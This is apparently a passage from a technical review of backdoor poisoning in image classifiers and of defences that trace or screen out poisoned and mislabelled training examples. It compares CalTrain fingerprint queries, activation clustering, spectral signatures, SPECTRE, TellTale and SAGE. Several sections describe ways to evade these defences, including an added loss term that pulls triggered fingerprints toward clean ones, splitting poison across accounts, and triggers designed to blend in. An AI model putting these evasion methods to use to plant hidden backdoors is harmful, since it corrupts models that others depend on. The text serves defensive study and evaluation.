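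Wrong labels also make a traceback method harder to score. The precision of Tomlinson's list is 6 out of 9, or 67%, if only poisoned images count as correct results, and 100% if mislabelled images count too. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which kind of bad data the method should find, and check the labels of the supposedly clean examples before they count false alarms.

### False alarms when poison is rare

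Gu and colleagues state in their abstract that CalTrain can "accurately and precisely discover" the bad examples, but they don't report precision or recall. Shan and colleagues later measured both for a different traceback method on the Trojaning Attack.

Both measures are necessary because poison is usually rare. Suppose a million training examples include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a method has 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, which means that it flags 1% of the clean examples. It finds 950 poisoned examples, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The precision is

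950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

so more than nine out of ten flagged examples are innocent. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the method could flag only about one clean example in 9,500.

In general, if π is the share of poisoned examples, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give an example with one attack for every 100 harmless cases. A detector that finds 99% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1%, raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. Its ROC curve still looks excellent, because it plots recall against the false alarm rate, and neither depends on how rare attacks are. Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for such problems, but warn that these measures also mislead if the test data contains an unrealistically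 large share of attacks, which may well be true of Buckley's merged class.

CalTrain searches only the predicted class, which can help a great deal if the model has many classes. The following results assume 1,000 poisoned examples, 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate:

| Examples searched | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| One class of 2,000 | 10 | 99% |
| One class of 500,000 | 4,990 | 16% |
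| Whole set of 1 million | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Whole set of 400 million | about 4 million | 0.02% |

The first row might describe a class in a face recogniser with 1,000 people. The second would fit a spam filter that divides a million emails into two classes. The last is realistic for data from the web. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's 400 million images and made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

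Triggered mistakes may also be rare among the mispredictions an investigator starts from. Suppose users report 10,000 mistakes, and triggers caused 10 of them. If a query about an ordinary mistake leads to a wrongful accusation 1% of the time, there will be about 100 wrongful accusations and at most 10 justified ones. A test should therefore include many ordinary mistakes and count how often the query points to an innocent contributor, but Gu and colleagues report queries only for triggered images.

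### Comparing fingerprints with other methods

Gu and colleagues did not compare fingerprinting with any other method. The simplest comparison is a random choice from the predicted class, and the estimate for Ridley Scott's photograph shows why it matters. Other useful comparisons would rank the images by their pixels, by feature vectors from earlier layers, and by estimated influence. A more elaborate method may be unnecessary. Arp and colleagues, for example, re-examined a neural network built to detect security flaws in program code and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same data.

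The comparison must also prevent methods from taking shortcuts. Arp and colleagues tested a detector of Android malware on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it found only 84.6%, though its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google Play was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

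Buckley's merged class allows a similar shortcut. The poisoned images are artificial and the clean ones are photographs, so a program that recognises artificial images could separate them without learning anything about the trigger. This affects CalTrain's query less because the query starts from a real photograph. But a comparison with methods that screen the training images directly would need poisoned photographs instead of artificial images.

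Researchers also have to choose the layer, the number of neighbours and any distance limit before they see the test results, or they may pick settings that happen to suit that one model. They can choose these settings using some trojaned models and then test the method on others.

### Removing the flagged examples

A method may find poisoned examples with high precision and recall but still miss enough of them for the attack to work. To check, researchers can delete the flagged examples, retrain the model from scratch with the same settings, and measure the attack success rate again. Gu and colleagues did not run this removal test.

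The poisoned examples that a method misses can be enough to keep a trojan working. At 95% recall, 50 of the 1,000 poisoned examples in the earlier calculation would remain, almost as many as the 57 that were enough for Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack. The nine images that Gu and colleagues show for each query may be enough to identify a contributor, but deleting nine images would hardly weaken an attack that used thousands. An investigator would have to use the list to find the contributor and then remove all of that contributor's data, including any examples that weren't poisoned.

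A removal test needs several models for comparison. One should be trained without any poison, because a trigger sometimes makes even a clean model predict the target class. Another should be trained after deleting as many random examples from the same class as the method removed. If random deletion weakens the attack just as much, the method's choice of examples did not help. Researchers should also repeat each run with different random starting weights and report how much the results vary. They should include clean accuracy, since a method could stop any attack by deleting most of the data.

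The same approach could show what caused the mistake about Tomlinson. Researchers would train four models: one on all the data, one without the poisoned images, one without the mislabelled photographs, and one without either. If removing the poisoned images corrected the answer but removing the mislabelled photographs did not, Gu and colleagues' explanation would be wrong about the mislabelled photographs. If the answer changed only when both groups were removed, either group alone would have been enough to cause the mistake.

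VGG-Face is a poor model for this test. Its trojan came from a separate round of retraining, so deleting the stand-ins that carry the trigger and repeating that round would remove the trojan almost by definition. Researchers would instead have to poison the original training set and train the whole model several times, so a smaller network would be more practical.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, provide some evidence that deleting suspicious examples often isn't enough. They tested Spectral Signatures, a defence that removes training examples with unusual feature vectors, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Attacks still succeeded 41.4% of the time on average when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 95.3% of the time when 20% was. They attribute the surviving trojans to poisoned examples that the filter missed. Spectral Signatures doesn't start from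 a misprediction, so a good traceback method might do better, but it would need to pass the same test.

### Attacks that try to avoid the query

Gu and colleagues tested only an attack that uses wrong labels, not clean-label poisoning. The result for Buckley's own photograph suggests that clean-label poison could be harder to trace. Like clean-label poison, that query image was a genuine photograph of the target with the trigger added, and its fingerprint lay among those of his clean photographs. If the fingerprints of clean-label poison also lay there, a query with Ridley Scott's triggered photograph might not find the poison. But a model trained on such poison could compute different fingerprints, so this would have to be tested.

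The paper also leaves out adaptive attackers, who would know about the fingerprints and adapt their attack to them. Its security analysis covers attempts to reconstruct the training data or to find out whether a particular example was in it, but not attempts to mislead the query. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers are adaptive and, where possible, that they know everything about the system. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything except its secret key is public.

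Someone who retrains the model, as in the Trojaning Attack, could try to make triggered images look like ordinary images of Buckley to the query. In addition to the usual loss L, they could make the following sum small:

L + λ ‖F(x) − C‖²

Here F(x) is the fingerprint of a triggered image, C is the average fingerprint of clean images of Buckley, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker has no real photographs of him but could use the stand-in to estimate C. A larger λ moves the fingerprints of triggered images closer to C but may make the trigger less reliable. A proper test would try several values of λ and report the attack success rate and the query's precision and recall for each. Fingerprinting would fail the test if the query stopped finding poison while the trigger still worked.

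The attacker would benefit from using few poisoned images. If the fingerprints no longer separated poisoned images from clean ones at all, the query would do no better than picking images at random. With 20 poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones, a random list of nine would contain no poisoned images about 84% of the time. With thousands of poisoned images, even a random list would probably contain some.

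A contributor who only supplies data can't change the loss, but could divide the poison among several accounts so that no single source stands out. They could also choose a trigger that already appears in someone else's data, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of every image. A query might then return that hospital's scans along with the poisoned ones. Tests should therefore measure whether the query identifies the right contributor as well as whether it finds poisoned examples.

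*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends testing defences against attacks designed to evade them, such as those that use a different trigger for each image, and reporting results for several trigger strengths and proportions of poisoned data. Varying the trigger from image to image would be an especially useful test of fingerprinting, because the query depends on what the poisoned images have in common.

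### How researchers test backdoor defences

Incomplete tests are common in this field. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. They recorded how each defence was tested:

| Practice | Share of the papers |
|---|---:|
| Published source code | about 80% |
| Used the simple image collections MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
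| Considered an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Used the full ImageNet collection | about 20% |
| Reported how well the attack was hidden | 5% (9 papers) |
| Reported how long the defence takes to run | about 5% |

About 67% of those at security conferences and 55% of those at AI conferences considered an adaptive attacker. These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. Abad and colleagues do point out that including an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works, and a weak attempt at evasion proves little.

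Most papers tested only one to five attacks, usually old ones with visible triggers and wrong labels. The two most common were the *BadNets* attack and the blended triggers of Chen and colleagues, both from 2017. CalTrain's test also used a visible trigger, but it was unusual in using a large face recogniser.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four types of network and three image collections. Many defences that worked on MNIST's handwritten digits failed on ImageNet, where they either left the trojan active or ruined the model's accuracy on clean images. Only Metasift, which checks the data before training, kept the attack success rate at 1% or less on ImageNet while preserving most of the accuracy on clean images.

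Some defences harmed models that had not been attacked. On CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD reduced the average clean accuracy of unpoisoned models to 3.6%. A single good run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made several defences look worse than they are. A developer who tuned a defence for ImageNet might get better results, but would need a trojaned model to tune it on. The study's classification covers defences that find poisoned training examples, detect trojans or remove them, but has no separate category for tracing a misprediction to its source. The study took more than 170 days of computing time, so few research groups could repeat it for every new method. Abad and colleagues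 propose a public list of baseline results, which would let researchers compare a new defence with earlier ones without rerunning those.

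## Finding examples that are merely mislabelled

When Gu and colleagues searched the images labelled as Buckley for poisoned examples, they also found photographs of other people that no attacker had planted. Label errors like these are far more common than trojans, and developers can look for them before a deployed model makes a mistake. Most methods for finding them come from research on data quality, where nobody is trying to hide the wrong labels.

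### What a wrong label does to a model

Unrelated labelling mistakes do little to reinforce one another, unlike poisoned examples that share a trigger. To label one photograph of Bob as "Alice" while still recognising him in other photographs, a network has to rely on details of that photograph, such as the angle of his head or a lamp behind him. Researchers call this memorising the label. The network may then misclassify only the few inputs that share those details, or none.

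Large numbers of wrong labels still reduce accuracy. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, and it classified 94% of test images correctly. A second network, trained with 10% of the labels flipped, classified 88% correctly. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that was measured against the labels after flipping, the network reproduced at least 32% of the wrong labels, because matching only the correct ones would give at most 90%.

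Mislabelled and poisoned examples differ, so a method that finds one kind may miss the other. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs separate tests of methods that trace predictions to training examples, one with randomly changed labels and one with a constant mark added to some examples of one class.

### Disagreement with the neighbours

One way to find a wrong label is to compare it with the labels of the training examples that have the most similar feature vectors. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) note that this needs a way of computing the vectors but no new classifier. A simple rule is to count how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours, taken from all classes, have a different label. If a photograph labelled "Alice" has eight neighbours labelled "Bob", one labelled "Carol" and one labelled "Alice", nine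 of the ten have a different label, and someone should check the photograph.

The rule can fail if the same mistake occurs many times. If a contributor has filed fifty similar photographs of Bob under "Alice", they may be one another's nearest neighbours, and their labels will match. The rule can also miss poison, because a trojaned model may place triggered photographs of different people, all labelled "Alice", close together. Feature vectors from a network trained without the poison would be more likely to place each photograph near others of the same person.

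### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) compare each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that example, so the model can't have memorised the label. They split the training data into four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeat this until every example has a prediction.

Some classes get higher probabilities than others, so each class j has its own threshold:

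t_j = average of p_j(x) over all examples x labelled j

Here p_j(x) is the predicted probability of class j. An example is suspect if its probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, only the one with the highest probability counts.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for Alice and 0.60 for Bob. A photograph labelled "Alice" scores 0.30 for Alice and 0.65 for Bob. The score for Bob is above his threshold, so the method flags the photograph as probably showing Bob. Another photograph, labelled "Bob", scores 0.70 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. The score for Alice is higher but still below her threshold, so the method keeps the label.

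In one test, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels. Confident learning found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. Removing the flagged examples before training raised a network's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which isn't true of a trojan. Each model also trains on about three quarters of the poison, so it will probably learn the trigger and predict "Alice" for the triggered photographs it hasn't seen, matching their wrong labels. Developers could instead hold out one contributor's data at a time. A model trained without any of the attacker's examples should predict different labels for them, unless the attacker has split them among several accounts.

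### Labels that the model learns late

A network learns patterns that many examples share early in training and tends to memorise exceptions later. Tracking its predictions during training can therefore expose a wrong label, even if the finished model reproduces that label perfectly. One method is to record when the model first predicts each example's label, then check the examples it took longest to learn.

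Another rule uses the margin between the given label and its strongest competitor. In the version that Pickler and colleagues recommend, the developer averages an example's predicted probabilities over all passes through the data and calculates

S = ln(highest average among the other classes / average for the given label)

A high value of S suggests a wrong label. Suppose a photograph of Bob is labelled "Alice". In three successive passes, its probability for Alice is 10%, 20% and 90%, and its probability for Bob is 80%, 70% and 5%. The averages are 40% for Alice and 51.7% for Bob, so S is 0.26. If S were calculated from the last pass alone, it would be −2.9, and the label would look correct.

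Pickler and colleagues compared more than twenty such rules, including versions of confident learning. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The results on datasets with real labelling errors were:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by best held-out confident learning | Missed by late-learning rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated human labels | 9.0% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 47.1% |
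| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 40.2% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 28.4% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 42.8% |

The number of flagged examples equals the number of wrong labels, so precision and recall are the same. On Food-101N, both are about 65% for the averaged margin. It did much better on artificial errors, missing only 7.2% when the researchers randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar gap for datasets in which annotators draw boxes around objects. Label-error detectors that earlier work had mostly tested on artificial errors struggled with real ones.

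*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that beats confident learning on pretrained networks, though its advantage shrinks when the network is trained from scratch. In one experiment, fine-tuning on the cleaned data cut test error by 33.8%. But every method did poorly on a medical dataset with only 546 training examples.

None of these results shows that training dynamics can expose a trojan. Poisoned examples share a trigger pattern, so a network may learn it as early as it learns to recognize a face.

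### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to find suspects in ten public datasets and showed them to human reviewers. Five people looked at each suspect, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the label. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Suspects confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
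|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST (digits) | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet validation set (photographs) | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |

Across all ten datasets, the average error rate was at least 3.3%, and reviewers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged examples as mislabelled. Many false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a runway seen from inside an aeroplane. The error rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the examples the method didn't flag.

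Later work found more errors in two of these datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, based on about 50 human votes per image. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier estimate. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Another third of the images show objects from several classes, which makes "wrong" hard to define. Guo found that this relabelling and an earlier one agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right.

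These ImageNet figures are for validation images, but an investigator tracing a misprediction needs to know about the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automatic check in which about 90% of the training labels matched a model's held-out predictions. The other 10% may be wrong, but no human reviewed them.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes. In a study by Volkov and colleagues, when the language model GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. The researchers conclude that people and models together produce better labels than either alone.

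### Comparing an example with verified ones

If an expert can verify a few examples of each class, a developer can check the rest against those. In *Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (2024), Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko train a network that takes two images and scores from 0 to 1 how likely they are to belong to the same class. To check a photograph labelled "Alice", the system pairs it with each verified photograph of Alice and averages the scores. The network trains only on verified images, so poison elsewhere in the data can't influence it.

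Krauß and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 handwritten digits, 5,625 of which carried a trigger and a false label. With ten verified digits per class, it flagged 5,616 of the poisoned digits but also 16,667 clean ones, a precision of 25%. They then added verified digits over five rounds, until they had 35 per class. The system now flagged 5,615 poisoned digits and 4,366 clean ones, a precision of 56%.

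In one intermediate round, 37 poisoned digits passed the check. A new model trained on the 47,202 digits that passed produced the attacker's chosen output for 50.72% of triggered inputs. Thirty-seven unrelated labelling mistakes in a set of that size would hardly affect the model, so a recall of 99.3% is excellent for finding ordinary errors but may be too low for finding poison.

The score doesn't show why a label is wrong. It averaged close to zero both for digits with a trigger (0.0042) and for digits with random labels (0.0179). During cleaning, the system caught only 4.64% of the poison that had correct labels.

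### Heat maps

Developers sometimes try to diagnose a model with heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a prediction. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps could expose wrong labels. For each image they took from the birds-and-dogs dataset, they compared two heat maps, one from a model trained with the correct label and one from a model trained with the wrong one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the heat-map method, which made them too similar to be useful for finding wrong labels.

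In another experiment, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. This time the heat maps did highlight the background, which the model had learned to rely on. A visible trigger also predicts the label, so a heat map may help an investigator find the trigger, even though it can't identify an isolated labelling mistake.

### What a fingerprint query adds and misses

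Screening a whole dataset flags examples whether or not their labels ever affected an answer. In the 2021 study, reviewers checked 5,440 flagged images from ImageNet's validation set and found that almost half were correctly labelled. Screening this way in a system like CalTrain would require contributors to disclose a similarly large number of confidential files. A fingerprint query starts from a mistake that mattered to a user and requires only the few files closest to it.

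The query can't find errors that nobody has noticed. If a hospital has labelled scans of a rare disease as healthy, the model may miss that disease for years before a doctor recognises the pattern, and until then developers have nothing to query. Developers can also use a query to choose which class or contributor to screen, much as three wrong photographs prompted the audit of Buckley's class.

Before searching for the cause of a reported misprediction, investigators should check that the prediction was wrong, because it may have been right and the label wrong. Guo found that ImageNet validation labels were wrong 28% of the time when a standard classifier's prediction differed from the label, and 61% of the time when the predictions of all 66 classifiers in one group differed from it.

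### Telling poison from error

Suppose an investigator has found 20 photographs labelled "Alice" that show other people. If 17 show Bob and three show his brother, someone has probably confused the two men with Alice. If the photographs show 15 different people, confusion is less likely, and the investigator should look for something else the photographs share.

Accidental mislabelling also tends to happen in both directions between two classes. In ImageNet's training set, confident learning was used to find 437 probable chameleons labelled "green lizard" and 435 probable green lizards labelled "chameleon". An attacker whose only target is Alice has no reason to label photographs of her as anyone else. But some trojans have several targets, and their wrong labels would be spread over many classes.

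If the photographs share a sticker, the investigator can add it to clean photographs of other people and run them through the model. If the model labels most of these people "Alice", that suggests the sticker is a trigger, because a handful of unrelated label errors can't have this effect. The investigator should also try other stickers of the same size, in case any large mark causes the same error.

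The linkage records then show where the photographs came from. A contributor who supplied 10% of Alice's class would account for about two of 20 suspect photographs if errors were equally common among all contributors. If 18 came from that contributor, chance is not a plausible explanation, though the contributor may only have been careless.

An accident can produce all these signs at once. For example, a hospital's export program might label every scan "healthy" while the hospital's scanner prints the same mark in the corner of each image. The wrong labels would then have one source, one class and one shared pattern, and the model may learn to answer "healthy" whenever the mark appears. The training data would look much like a planted trojan, and the investigator would have to examine the export program to find out that it was an accident.

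## When poisoned examples stand apart in feature space, and when they do not

An investigator who runs a fingerprint query assumes that the poisoned examples share some features inside the model. Developers can use the same assumption to look for poisoning before anything goes wrong, by checking each class for a group of examples that stands apart from the rest.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for why such a group often forms. One is that the model learns a very strong response to the trigger in order to outweigh Bob's face in a photograph labelled "Alice", and only poisoned examples produce that response. The other is that the model may learn the trigger as a separate task from recognising faces, in which case nothing in training makes it represent the clean and poisoned "Alice" photographs similarly.

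### Two methods from 2018

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the suspect data and recorded the last hidden layer's output for every training example. They compressed each output to 10 numbers, then used k-means to divide each class into two groups. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of a fixed number of group averages.

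Because k-means produces two groups even in a clean class, the developer needs another sign that the smaller one is poisoned. Its size can help, since clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in most classes with 15% poison the smaller group held about 15% of the examples. The most reliable check was to retrain the model without the suspect group, then classify that group with the new model. Clean examples mostly received the labels they already had, while poisoned ones usually received the label of the class they came from.

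When 10% of a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came mainly from what the network had learned. Activation clustering also found every poisoned film review when the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade the method.

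Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead:

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x_i) is the example's feature vector and R̄ is the average for its class. The top singular direction, v, is the unit vector along which the class's feature vectors vary most once R̄ is subtracted. The developer assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many from each class, highest scores first, and retrains the model.

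Suppose the feature vector has two numbers, one for the lighting and one for the trigger. The class "Alice" has two clean photographs at (1, 0), two at (−1, 0), and a poisoned one at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). If we subtract it from each vector, the squares of the first numbers add up to 4 and the squares of the second numbers add up to 20, so v, the direction of greatest variation, is (0, 1). Each clean photograph scores (0 − 1)² = 1, and the poisoned one scores (5 − 1)² = 16.

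With a weaker trigger, the poisoned photograph might be at (0, 1). The two sums are then 4 and 0.8, so v becomes (1, 0). The clean photographs still score 1, but the poisoned one scores 0, so the developer would delete clean photographs first.

Tran and colleagues prove that the score reliably separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. If only 0.4% is poisoned, as in the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10, they have to be about 39σ apart. The method can also work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

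In most tests on CIFAR-10, no more than a few of the 250 or 500 poisoned images remained. In the worst main result, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% in a clean model. Abad and colleagues' later tests on CIFAR-100 were much less favourable. Researchers now use both methods mainly as baselines, though *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes a version of the spectral score, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of program code.

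### Why the groups can overlap

A model is less likely to separate clean-label poison from clean examples, because each poisoned photograph of Alice already shows the features that go with its label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on classes with 100 clean-label poisoned images each. The method was set to flag 135 images per class, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poison. A random choice of 135 would have included more than a dozen poisoned images. As in the weak-trigger example, the direction of greatest variation probably had little to do with the poison.

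A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, to make a model identify Bob, but nobody else, as Alice when he wears a sticker, the attacker adds photographs of Bob with the sticker labelled "Alice" and photographs of other people with the sticker labelled correctly. The model then has to rely on both the sticker and Bob's features. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) reports that this makes clean and poisoned feature vectors harder to tell apart.

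The same paper proposes a defence, SCAn, which treats each feature vector as a typical vector for its class plus a variation, such as a smile, that can occur in any class. SCAn treats a class as suspect if two typical vectors describe it much better than one.

Qi and colleagues designed attacks specifically to mix the groups. Like the source-specific attacker, they left some triggered images correctly labelled. They also used weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than on the final inputs, so the poisoned examples had less in common but the trojan still worked. They tested four screening methods on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. The fourth, SPECTRE, refines spectral signatures by first estimating how clean examples vary and rescaling the feature vectors accordingly. The methods found the following shares of the poison:

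| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint image blended into the picture | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Source-specific | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image, designed to mix | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Patches, designed to mix | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

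Each figure is an average of three runs, so 33.3% may mean that a method found all the poison in one run and none in the other two. SPECTRE handled all the ordinary attacks, including the clean-label and source-specific ones. But the two attacks designed to mix the groups still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after the model was retrained on the data SPECTRE had cleaned.

Reducing the number of poisoned images from 150 to 50 was not enough to hide the ordinary blended attack, and SPECTRE still found 84.0% of them. The attacks designed to mix did need a low number to stay hidden, and they became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. Mixing also made the blended attack less reliable, reducing its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5% even without a defence.

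Several attackers may also poison the same dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the images. Of the existing defences, spectral signatures did best overall, but three of the attacks still worked nearly every time.

### Following the loss through training

Some defences track how the model learns each example instead of where its feature vector ends up. An early one, anti-backdoor learning, relies on the assumption that a network's loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) tested it against an attack that takes longer to learn because it has a different target for each original class. The attack still worked 93.93% of the time.

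Alex and colleagues therefore look for any unusual loss curve, whether the network learns the example quickly or slowly. Their method, BaDLoss, compares each curve with those of 250 verified clean examples and discards the 40% of training examples whose curves differ most. This reduced the average success rate of the seven attacks to 7.98%, compared with 64.48% for the other defences. But most of the discarded images must have been clean.

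*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces TellTale, a method that needs no verified examples. The developer trains a model as usual and records each example's loss after every pass through the data. After training, the developer discards the losses from before the model settled, because poisoned and clean examples differ more clearly after that point. A neural network for sequences compresses the rest of each example's loss curve, and a Fourier transform then separates slow fluctuations from fast ones.

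Two loss curves can have the same average but fluctuate differently. The losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 both average 0.2, but the first sequence changes at every step and the second changes only once. Without the Fourier transform, TellTale found only 83.30% of the poisoned images in one test and wrongly flagged 40.10% of the clean ones.

In the last step, a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN separates the suspect examples from the rest. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset largely intact. When Gao and colleagues used k-means instead, it flagged about half of a clean dataset. Their results on CIFAR-10 with DBSCAN were:

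| Attack | Poisoned share of the data | Poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Source-specific | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Blended image, designed to mix | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| None | 0% | – | 1.24% |

The blended attack that defeated all four feature-space methods hardly affected TellTale, but Qi and colleagues designed it to mix feature vectors, not loss curves. Gao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to make the loss curves of poisoned examples look normal.

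The low false alarm rates can still come with low precision. In the Narcissus test, only 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. TellTale found about 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean images. Its precision was therefore about 7%, which is too low to justify accusing contributors.

TellTale also works for models without classes, since they also have a loss. In a test on a model that estimates people's ages, TellTale found all the poisoned photographs and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

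### Comparing examples with a few verified ones

SAGE, by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, starts from a small set of training examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the standard set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Each remaining training example i gets the score

g_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

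where s_ij is the cosine similarity between its feature vector and that of verified example j, and g_j is 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar examples. The developer removes any example that scores at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean ones. Its score is

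2 exp(8) / (2 exp(8) + 20 exp(5)) = 0.67

so the developer removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned images were 0.7, the score would be 0.42 and the image would stay.

The feature vectors come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which is not one of the datasets under attack. They trained it to place similar images close together, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to separate the classes. An attacker can influence where the suspect model places the poisoned examples because that model learned from them, and attacks designed to mix poisoned and clean examples do this. The poison can't change the features of Han and colleagues' network because that network never trained on it.

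A trojaned model amplifies the trigger, which is why activation clustering worked so much better on its feature vectors than on raw pixels. A separate network that was never trained on the trigger has not learned to amplify it, though the verified poisoned examples help compensate by showing what to look for.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks without triggers, each with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data, and between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images but still reduced the success rate from 30% to 10%.

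The results for clean-label attacks with triggers were mixed. SAGE reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91.2% to 13.1%. Activation clustering reduced it further, to 4.3%, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat more. In three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects the images most useful to poison, the trigger still worked at least 89% of the time after activation clustering and 27% to 46% of the time after SAGE.

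### Starting from a known misprediction

A screening method has to discover that a class contains a second group of examples. An investigator who starts from a known misprediction already has an input that carries the trigger and knows which class to search. Searching that class for the training examples nearest to the input in feature space can find the poisoned ones even if they don't form an obvious group, as long as they are closer to the input than the clean ones are.

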